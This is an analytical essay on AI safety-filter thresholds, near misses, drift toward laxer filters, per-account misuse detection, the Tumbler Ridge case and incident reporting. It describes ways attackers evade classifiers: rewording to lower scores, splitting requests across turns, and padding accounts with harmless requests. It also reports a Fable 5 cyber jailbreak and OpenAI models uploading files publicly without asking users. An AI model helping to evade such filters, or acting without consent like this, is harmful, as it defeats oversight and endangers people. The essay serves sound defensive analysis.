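| 0.90 | 400 | 250 | 600 | Ordinary |

The traffic is the same, but 600 more risky-looking exchanges go through each day. Blocks and near misses both fall, as they would if the traffic had become safer. An exchange scoring 0.82 would have been blocked at first, then reviewed as a near miss, and finally ignored.

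The remedy is to count exchanges at fixed reference scores, regardless of the threshold. In the table, the number allowed at 0.80 or above rises from 0 to 600, which is clearly not an improvement. When the provider replaces the classifier, it can run both versions on the same traffic to find a new reference score. If 0.1% of exchanges scored at least 0.80 under the old classifier and 0.1% score at least 0.62 under the new one, 0.62 is a reasonable starting point.

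The provider also needs a log of changes. Each entry should give the old and new settings, the evidence, the person who approved the change, and its expected effect on false positives and misses. The log should also show how the current filter compares with the original as well as the last version. If the provider accepts any update that lowers recall by at most two percentage points, ten permitted updates could take recall from 45% to 25%.

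### Near misses that look like successes

Even a provider that counts its near misses correctly may draw the wrong conclusion from them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss where luck helped avert failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the failed manager differently from both.

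In further experiments, people who received information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed both groups the same failure data, but only the near-miss group read an extra paragraph about the near misses. That group felt safer, but didn't necessarily lower its estimate of how likely failure was. Dillon and Tinsley suggest the feeling comes from association, while the estimate comes from applying rules.

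A good outcome can justify lowering an estimate of risk, but usually only slightly. Suppose a manager thinks a procedure fails either 1% or 20% of the time, with both rates equally likely. The estimated risk is then 10.5%, and after one success, Bayes' rule lowers it to 9.5%.

After a safety classifier's threshold changes, a month without reports of harm is almost no evidence that the change was safe. Suppose an allowed exchange has a 10% chance of being harmful, and people report one in 1,000 harmful exchanges. If no one reports the exchange, the chance that it was harmful falls only from 10% to 9.99%.

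People can also read a near miss as a warning. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when near misses raise risk-taking and when they lower it. According to a summary quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, rather than as one that almost did. The first interpretation seems to be more common, since an article from AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, concludes that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

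A provider's reviewers have particular reason to find near misses reassuring. In the illustrative audit, they judged 360 of 400 near misses harmless. Managers who read that "90% of near misses were harmless" may be inclined to raise the threshold, but they may be inclined to lower it if they read that "about 400 harmful answers a day scored just below the threshold." Both statements are correct, so a report to management should include both.

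These experiments are limited evidence about AI companies. They tested individuals who had to make a choice based on a description of events, whereas a provider can label thousands of exchanges and follow a written rule. But someone still has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false positive, and a manager who feels safe will probably give misses less weight.

### Challenger and normalised deviance

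The best-known account of an organisation growing used to warnings is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at launch was 36°F.

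The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger because she wanted a case of an organisation breaking its own rules. She found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision process, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights and tried repairs, but the shuttle kept returning safely and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. NASA also waived the O-ring requirements so it could keep flying with minor erosion. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, and told Retro Report, a documentary producer, that NASA staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

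In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage didn't alarm the engineers at the time. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and its regularity seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The same thing happened with foam that broke off the fuel tank, which led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

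Each of these has a plausible counterpart in a provider's logs. A bad week of near misses may precede a quiet one, a strange jailbreak may look like a one-off, and 4,000 near misses a day may come to seem normal. NASA's records also had the problem of the moving band. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA's system tracked only anomalies outside previous experience, so each new kind of damage widened the range of anomalies it left out. It also kept no record of waivers.

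Vaughan also blames NASA's organisational structure. Senior reviewers depended on project teams for their information, so reviews designed to challenge decisions ended up approving them. Internal safety staff got their money and authority from the agency they were checking, and an independent panel inspected only occasionally. A provider could reduce this risk by giving its audit team a separate budget and direct access to the logs, so that the team launching a product doesn't also decide which misses management sees.

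Security researchers have already applied the idea to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Companies may keep accepting this weakness because no widely reported attack has yet caused them serious economic harm.

There are good objections to comparing filters to Challenger. NASA flew with damage that its own requirements had ruled out, whereas every provider expects its classifier to miss something. Raising a threshold after a careful audit is an ordinary trade-off. It becomes deviance only if the provider has set a limit, such as a maximum rate of missed harm, and keeps relaxing it because nothing bad seems to have happened. Without a written limit, a provider can't tell whether it is making an ordinary trade-off or drifting into deviance.

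Hindsight is another problem, as it was with the near misses that preceded the plane crashes. Many organisations may have relaxed a rule for similar reasons without harm. Vaughan stresses that the O-ring damage looked like a sign of danger only afterwards. The engineers also lacked the data to prove their case before the launch. A provider can usually collect more labels within days, so it has less excuse than NASA for relying on a run of good luck.

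### What deployers can change

A filter can also loosen without any decision by the provider, because deployers choose many of the settings. Microsoft's Azure service classifies text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, grades each as safe, low, medium or high severity, and blocks medium and high by default. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, any customer can tighten the filter to block low severity too, or loosen it to block only high severity. Customers need approval to turn the filter off or to use annotate-only mode, which labels content without blocking it. In the December 2025 version of the page, only "managed customers" could apply, and no one else could become one.

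Azure can return severity labels even for levels that a customer doesn't block. A deployer that blocks only high-severity content can therefore still collect medium-severity results as near misses. The default setting would have blocked that medium-severity content, so when a deployer changes the setting, it also changes which results count as near misses.

Deployers can also override the filter for a single request by naming a different one in the request header, unless the request includes an image. One application may therefore run several filters at once, so the deployer needs to log which one handled each exchange. Microsoft advises customers to "Start restrictive, then relax" and to repeat their measurements after any change. Its guide describes this as starting with "higher severity thresholds", but a higher threshold on Azure's scale blocks less, so a deployer that followed the wording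 literally would start with the loosest filter.

Google has loosened its default filters. An older version of its guide to the Gemini models says that, by default, the adjustable filters block content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. The current version, *Safety settings*, says they are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later. Google's reason is the "inherent safety" of the models, which can refuse harmful requests themselves. Google always blocks some core harms, such as content that endangers children. A deployer that relied on the defaults could have lost the adjustable filters by upgrading to a newer model.

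On Google's cloud platform, the default setting, off, also returns no safety scores, so a deployer that keeps it collects no near misses. A restricted setting called BLOCK_NONE returns scores without blocking anything. A deployer without access to it could block only high-risk content and keep the scores for everything else, since the sample output in Google's *Safety and content filters* includes scores for responses that weren't blocked.

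Amazon's Bedrock service sorts content by the classifier's confidence that it is harmful. Amazon's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four filter strengths. "None" blocks nothing, "low" blocks only high-confidence content, "medium" also blocks medium-confidence content, and "high" also blocks low-confidence content. In Azure, a low threshold is the strictest, so the opposite naming could easily confuse a deployer moving from one service to the other.

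Bedrock also has a detect mode, which reports what the filter finds but takes no action, much like shadow deployment. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends it for finding both false positives and misses, but its worked example covers only false positives. In that example, the filter flags a text as violent with low confidence, and a deployer that doesn't want to block the text lowers the filter strength.

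| Service | Blocked by default | How a deployer can see scores or labels without blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Medium and high severity | Labels for severity levels below the block setting; annotate-only mode with approval |
| Gemini 2.5 and later on Google Cloud | Nothing, in the adjustable categories | BLOCK_NONE, a restricted setting |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the strength the deployer selects | Detect mode |

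### The same question, a different severity

The meaning of a score can change even if nobody adjusts the threshold. On 28 January 2026, a developer at LG Electronics asked Microsoft why the Azure filter had become less strict. Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, gave two examples in Korean, a request for the latest technology news and one for news about the situation in Yemen. The filter had previously blocked both as high-severity violence. Now it rated them low and let them through, although LG hadn't changed its configuration.

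Lee asked whether this was an improvement, a loss of sensitivity or a temporary fault. A week later, a Microsoft moderator replied that the customer had confirmed a fix using content filter settings that Microsoft supplied, and closed the case. The moderator described the problem instead as sensitive prompts getting past the filter and did not say whether the classifier had changed, so the cause is not clear from the public thread.

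Both questions look harmless, so the new ratings may well have been more accurate. But two harmless prompts can't show whether the ratings of harmful ones dropped too. A deployer with a saved set of harmless and harmful prompts could have rescored it that day to see whether only the harmless ones had dropped to low, which would mean the filter had improved, or the harmful ones had as well, which would mean it had loosened.

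OpenAI warns deployers that upgrades to its moderation model may require recalibration. Google doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released. This keeps scores comparable for longer, but the filter also keeps missing the same kinds of content until the deployer upgrades to a newer model.

### Fable 5, from June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin in its filters than it had used for any earlier model, and both tightened and loosened the filters within two months.

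A margin protects against jailbreaks as well as ordinary errors. Suppose a dangerous request scores 0.8, and an attacker finds wording that lowers its score to 0.5. The disguised request gets through a filter with a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.4 would still block it, but would also block every harmless exchange that scores between 0.4 and 0.7. According to Anthropic, a minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but reaches only content inside the margin, while more serious ones unlock the harmful behaviour beyond it.

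At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to a weaker one on roughly 8% of its benchmark tasks. Some of the triggers may have been correct, so neither figure is a false positive rate.

The evidence on misses came from people trying to get past the filter. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside tester sent harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. These results show that the filter was hard to get past, but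 not how many harmful exchanges it missed in ordinary use.

In one reported miss, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

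Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It found that eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. It also opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks.

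In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter, which had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with more detailed exemptions for benign uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. The announcement gives no figure for misses, only a statement that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

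| Change | Published about false positives | Published about misses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June: launch with a wide margin | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing; partial progress by the UK institute |
| 1 July: tighter cyber classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, with no figure | Amazon's technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
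| August: narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No figure |

Anthropic reported how much each of the two later changes reduced one kind of error, but gave no figure for the other kind, which might have increased. Raising the threshold alone could have cut fallbacks by 85%, so that figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from better judgement. OpenAI's announcement of its image classifier for child abuse material was more informative because it compared the old and new tools on both flags raised and abusive images found. Anthropic could have run the old and new biology classifiers on the same harmful test set and published both recall figures, or labelled a random sample of the requests that the update newly let through.

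The August change isn't clear evidence of drift caused by complaints. Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to narrow the biology filter as soon as possible, and it improved the classifier before doing so. The June suspension also shows that misses don't always go unnoticed. When a government learns of a miss, a developer can be pushed to tighten a filter faster than thousands of complaints would push it to loosen one, even if the miss was minor, as Anthropic argued this one was. Neither complaints nor misses that come to light reliably show how much harm is getting through.

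Anthropic's help page mainly collects user reports of wrongly blocked requests, which the company says help it narrow its safeguards. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests in biology and two other areas, which it describes as the categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. It doesn't give those rates or a similar comparison for harmful requests that its filters fail to block.

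### The case for loosening

A filter that never loosens would also fail. When Fable 5's biology filter blocked nearly everything, clinicians and people who wanted help understanding their symptoms or lab results got a weaker model. Even after the August update, Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of that work necessarily looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

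Over-blocking can reduce safety too. A deployer that loses customers because of false positives may switch the filter off where the provider allows it, or move to a model with weaker safeguards. Either way, the original provider no longer sees the near misses.

A better classifier can also need a smaller margin. Suppose the current classifier gives equally dangerous requests scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. To catch 99% of them, the provider has to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.57. If a new classifier halves the standard deviation to 0.05, a threshold of about 0.68 catches the same 99%. The provider can then allow harmless requests that score between 0.57 and 0.68 without missing more of the dangerous ones. Keeping the old threshold would catch a few more dangerous requests, but the false positives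 would remain.

This argument holds only if the new classifier is more consistent on the requests that matter, including disguised ones. If the provider measures the narrower spread only on ordinary test prompts, an attacker's rewording may still lower a score by 0.3, and the smaller margin will let more of those requests through. The provider should therefore repeat its jailbreak tests at the new threshold before release.

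A provider can also loosen the filter for only some users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. If a verified toxicologist and an anonymous user send the same question, the toxicologist is presumably less likely to intend harm, which supports a higher threshold for verified users. The provider would need to audit the verified group separately, because a stolen or misused account would also have the looser filter.

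## Combining near misses from the same account

An attacker who rewords a request until it works may produce several exchanges that score just below the threshold. A filter that scores each exchange separately will allow them all, even though together they look suspicious.

Suppose near misses make up 0.4% of exchanges for ordinary accounts, as in the illustrative traffic, and 10% for accounts that are misusing the service. (The 10% and the other figures in the examples below are invented.) An exchange from a misusing account is then 25 times as likely to be a near miss as one from an ordinary account. But if only one account in 100,000 is misusing the service, a single near miss raises the probability that an account is misusing it to just one in 4,000.

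### Adding up the evidence

Averaging an account's scores doesn't work, because an average can't exceed the highest score. Twenty exchanges that each score 0.6 average 0.6, the same as a single one. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) calls this the "weighted-average ceiling" and instead adds up three signals from a conversation: its highest risk, how persistently risk recurs, and how many categories of risk appear. On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, this method caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. That would be too many false positives for a rare harm. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack, the method would flag about 1,300 harmless conversations for each attack it caught. The attacks and the harmless conversations also came from different datasets, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

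A count with decay is simpler. Each day, the provider multiplies the old count by a constant and adds the new near misses:

Cₜ = d × Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ

With d at 0.9, a near miss loses half its weight in about a week. For a user with 10 exchanges a day, the count settles around 0.4 if they use the service normally and around 10 if they misuse it. However, the count would also settle around 10 for an ordinary user with 250 exchanges a day, so it penalises heavy use.

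Summing log-likelihood ratios avoids this by also counting the exchanges that weren't near misses. Each near miss adds ln(0.10/0.004), or 3.22, to the account's total. Every other exchange adds ln(0.90/0.996), which is −0.10. For an account with five near misses in 50 exchanges, the total is

5 × 3.22 − 45 × 0.101 ≈ 11.5

and e^11.5 is about 100,000. This record is therefore about 100,000 times as likely from a misusing account as from an ordinary one.

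An account with exactly five near misses in 50 exchanges is only about 50% likely to be misusing the service, because misusing accounts are so rare. Suppose that ten of a million accounts, each with 50 exchanges, are misusing the service. About two of those ten will have exactly five near misses, and so will about two of the 999,990 ordinary accounts.

All these methods miss an attacker who splits a dangerous question into parts that each score 0.05. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations like this, in which a filter approves every message but the session as a whole becomes unsafe. Detecting them requires a classifier that reads the messages together. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) proposes one that can update its score after each turn and raise an alert as soon as the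 score passes a threshold.

### Separate limits for review and action

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running total like the one above and stops when it reaches an upper or a lower limit. A provider could use two upper limits, a low one for sending the account to a reviewer and a much higher one for restricting it:

| Limit | Likelihood ratio | Running total | Probability of misuse | Ordinary accounts that ever reach it | Typical time for a misusing account |
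|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1% | At most 1 in 1,000 | 30 exchanges |
| Action | 10 million | 16.1 | 99% | At most 1 in 10 million | 70 exchanges |

The account with five near misses has a total of 11.5, so a reviewer would read its exchanges but the provider wouldn't restrict it automatically. A 1% probability of misuse is enough for a review because a user who is reviewed by mistake loses some privacy but keeps their account.

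Wald's lower limit would end the test in the user's favour. That suits a factory testing a batch of parts, but an account can change hands, or its owner's intentions can change. If the total is allowed to keep falling, 500 ordinary exchanges lower it to about −44, and a thief who takes over the account could have 13 near misses in a row before it got back above zero. The provider can prevent this by never letting the total fall below zero, as in CUSUM. This causes more false alarms, because every account keeps getting new chances to reach the upper limit. The guarantee becomes at most one false review per 1,000 exchanges on average, or up to 1,000 a day in the illustrative traffic.

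Attackers can also pad their record with harmless exchanges. About 32 of these cancel one near miss, and a script can easily send 32 requests for recipes. Padding doesn't affect the decayed count, so a provider could use both measures.

### The toxicologist's account

The 50% figure is still too high because it was calculated as if all ordinary accounts had the same near-miss rate. A toxicologist asks about poisons every working day, and perhaps 10% of those exchanges are near misses too. If one account in 10,000 belongs to such a specialist, the imaginary million accounts include 100 specialists, and about 18 of them will have exactly five near misses in 50 exchanges. The probability that an account with this record belongs to someone misusing the service then falls from 50% to about 8%.

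Collecting more near misses hardly helps. There are ten specialists for every misusing account, and both produce near misses at the same rate, so the probability that an account is misusing the model can never rise above one in 11. The running total would still keep climbing. The chemistry tutoring service in the earlier example, with near misses in 6.4% of its exchanges, would pass the action limit after about 145 exchanges, or roughly four minutes.

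Near misses also cluster within conversations. Suppose all five came in a row, as follow-ups to one question about an antidote, and that after one near miss, both kinds of account are equally likely to have another on the next turn. Then only the first near miss helps distinguish them, and the likelihood ratio for the whole record drops from 100,000 to about 0.3, which slightly favours an ordinary account.

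The provider can correct for clustering by counting a group of related near misses as one. To recognise specialists, it needs evidence other than the number of near misses, such as whether the questions are about treating poisoning or about concealing it. It should also calibrate its probabilities on labelled accounts, as it would a classifier's scores.

### What companies do now

Microsoft looks for patterns in how customers use the AI models it hosts on Azure. Its abuse score depends on how often its classifiers detect harmful content, how severe the content is, whether the behaviour seems intentional (repeated jailbreak attempts are one of Microsoft's examples), and how the pattern is changing. Microsoft doesn't publish the formula or the limits.

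A language model normally reviews the flagged content first, and an employee may review it if the model's confidence is too low. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before facing suspension. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for customers exempt from human review.

The customer here is usually a business with many users of its own. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a panel that helps the business find the source of a problem by listing users whose behaviour has led to blocked content. A user with 50 near misses and no blocks wouldn't be listed. Microsoft's healthcare agent service uses a simpler rule. According to Microsoft, it blocks a user after several problematic prompts in a short period. The deployer can unblock the user.

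OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a staged review of ChatGPT accounts. Trained staff assess flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal bans and other enforcement decisions.

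### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account and that human reviewers had then considered banning it and referring it to police. The company banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, although it had a system for catching banned users who return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's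 chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits, including survivors, victims' families and the British Columbia government, allege that OpenAI had clearer warning than this. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports their claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. The Next Web (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and that leadership decided against a referral. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT reinforced the user's violent thinking. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits,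 arguing that it had no duty to warn police and that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech.

정 (2026), a Korean lawyer, points out in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that falling short of a company's own threshold doesn't settle whether the company had a legal duty to report. It is also unproven how specific the conversations were, who made the decision, and whether a report would have prevented the attack. More evidence may come soon, because on 3 December a judge ordered the release of the chat logs, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Only what the user had written by June 2025 can show whether the decision made that month was reasonable.

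OpenAI's automated detection flagged the first account, so it was not a near miss for that system. The case was about a second threshold, for deciding whether to tell police. A lower classifier threshold wouldn't have changed that decision, because people had already read the conversations.

If a provider keeps a separate total of near misses for each account, a banned user can start again from zero by opening a new one. Linking a person's accounts prevents this, but it requires the provider to keep identifying information about people it has banned, and a false match would count one person's near misses against another.

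### How OpenAI changed its referrals

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria so that a case could qualify even if the user hadn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence.

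OpenAI later added steps short of a police referral. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and that several such endings could lead to a temporary pause of the account. This also combines events from the same account, but it counts ended chats instead of near misses.

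OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those numbers, readers can't tell how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals or how often referrals were justified. OpenAI has promised regular safety reports from early 2027.

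For scale, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter. Those reports often concern an image that is itself illegal, whereas a referral about future violence depends on a prediction.

### Missed warnings and wrongful referrals

Tumbler Ridge shows the harm that can follow a missed warning, but one case isn't enough to set the referral threshold. That also requires knowing how many other banned accounts looked similar but belonged to people who never attacked anyone.

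Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 10 belong to people who will carry out an attack. Reviewers rank the accounts by apparent danger. The top 200 include four of the attackers, and the top 2,000 include eight. Referring the top 2,000 to police instead of the top 200 therefore adds four attackers and 1,796 people who would never have attacked anyone, or 449 wrongful referrals for each additional attacker. If police can prevent only a quarter of the attacks they learn about, there are about 1,800 wrongful referrals for each additional attack prevented.

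Even that might be worth it if a wrongful referral led only to a short conversation with a trained officer, but it could also lead to an armed raid or weeks in jail. OpenAI's evidence that referrals work includes the case of a Brazilian man whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The public record doesn't establish whether police prevented a murder or wrongfully detained him. Either way, investigators need both sides of a conversation to judge it.

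Referrals could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone with violent thoughts may stop discussing them with a chatbot if police might read the conversation, and the provider would then lose the chance to direct them to a doctor or a crisis line. There is little evidence that 200 referrals a quarter would have this effect, but referring every banned account would make it more likely.

Tracking accounts reduces users' privacy even when nobody contacts the police, because the provider has to link a person's exchanges over time. The provider can limit this by storing only a running total and deleting the text on schedule, but reviewers will then have less to read when the total reaches a limit. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect risks of psychological harm in chatbot conversations, goes further and recommends analysing only the AI's responses. It also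 warns against using the results to judge specific users. This advice is sensible for measuring how a model behaves, but a provider that followed it everywhere couldn't act on a run of near misses from one account.

The better compromise is to require stronger evidence for actions that are harder to undo. A run of near misses can justify a review, and a reviewer's finding can justify a ban that the user can appeal. A police referral should depend on what the person wrote and on an assessment by people trained to judge threats, never on a likelihood ratio alone. If an emergency leaves no time for a full assessment, the provider should still send police the surrounding conversation and explain what it doesn't know.

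The provider can also study near misses at the referral threshold. To help estimate how many warnings it missed, it could give independent experts a random sample of accounts that it banned but didn't refer, and ask which ones they would have referred, without telling them the original decision. It could also ask police what they found after each referral, which would help estimate how many referrals were wrongful.

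## Reporting near misses outside the company

The illustrative provider's audit found that about 850 harmful exchanges a day get past its filter. Apart from special cases such as child sexual abuse images, the main AI laws in Europe, California and New York wouldn't require the provider to tell anyone. Those laws mostly require a report only after serious harm, and a provider rarely learns what a user did with an answer.

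### What counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares current definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts an event as an incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as an injury or a violation of human rights. It calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident.

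| Definition | Does it cover events without harm? | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | Yes, if harm nearly happened | None |
| OECD: incident | No | None |
| OECD: hazard | Yes, if harm was plausible | None |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | No | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53: critical safety incident | Only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

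New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition.

The EU deadlines in the table apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot provider is more likely to fall under a separate duty, in effect since August 2025, for the most capable general-purpose models. That duty also covers serious incidents but not near misses. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets its own deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

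Suppose someone asks how to conceal a poison, the exchange scores 0.75, and the model gives a useful answer. If the user does nothing with the answer, the exchange might be an OECD hazard, but the provider has no duty to report it in the EU or California. If the user kills someone, the EU duty could apply, provided the provider finds out. California's probably wouldn't, because the state defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A student's question about antidotes could also score 0.75, but it wouldn't be an incident under any of these definitions.

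Even a law that covered every confirmed miss would work badly if it required a separate report for each one. At 850 misses a day, the illustrative provider would file about 310,000 reports a year, many of them about the same few tricks. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. It seems better to require individual reports for rare, severe misses and regular statistics for the rest.

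### Disclosure by choice

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved, and announced a procedure for disclosing similar ones. In one incident, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if reviewers overrule them.

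The procedure favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, so it can cover events that the harm-based laws leave out. But it depends on someone noticing an unusual event, and nobody will flag a harmful near miss when hundreds occur on an ordinary day. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many consequential AI failures go unnoticed in this way, because they look plausible and people get used to them before recognising the danger.

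### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A count of misses treats a mild insult and a working cyberweapon as equal. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after its suspension, it also published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic hopes it will let developers and governments describe the risk from a jailbreak in the same terms. Assessors score the technique on four axes:

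- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the computed level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the technique exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists.

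If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. A breach that reaches only borderline content in the safety margin gets this grade if attackers could get the same results elsewhere. The technique behind June's export controls would presumably be CJS-0, since Anthropic found that other models could do the same. A grade that Anthropic and the US government both accepted in advance might have led to a different response. They would still have had to agree on the capability gain, which is the hardest axis to judge and the one a developer has most reason to score low.

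Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but today the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it.

The scale grades techniques, so it can't be applied directly to a classifier near miss, which is a single exchange. From one exchange, a reviewer can judge how much the answer would help an attacker, but not how broadly the technique works or how easy it is to find. The provider could first group harmful near misses that use the same technique and then grade the technique. If one odd wording appears in its logs in 60 near misses from 45 unrelated accounts, covering eight kinds of attack, the technique is clearly broad and easy to find.

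The moving baseline is a bigger problem for statistics. Suppose a provider reports 12 techniques at CJS-3 one year and four the next. Its filter may have improved, or other companies' models may have caught up, so the same answers now count as a smaller gain. If five companies let through the same kind of attack code, each could grade its miss at zero because the other four models also write it. A provider that uses the scale in public reports should regrade a fixed set of old misses each year to show how much of any fall comes from the baseline.

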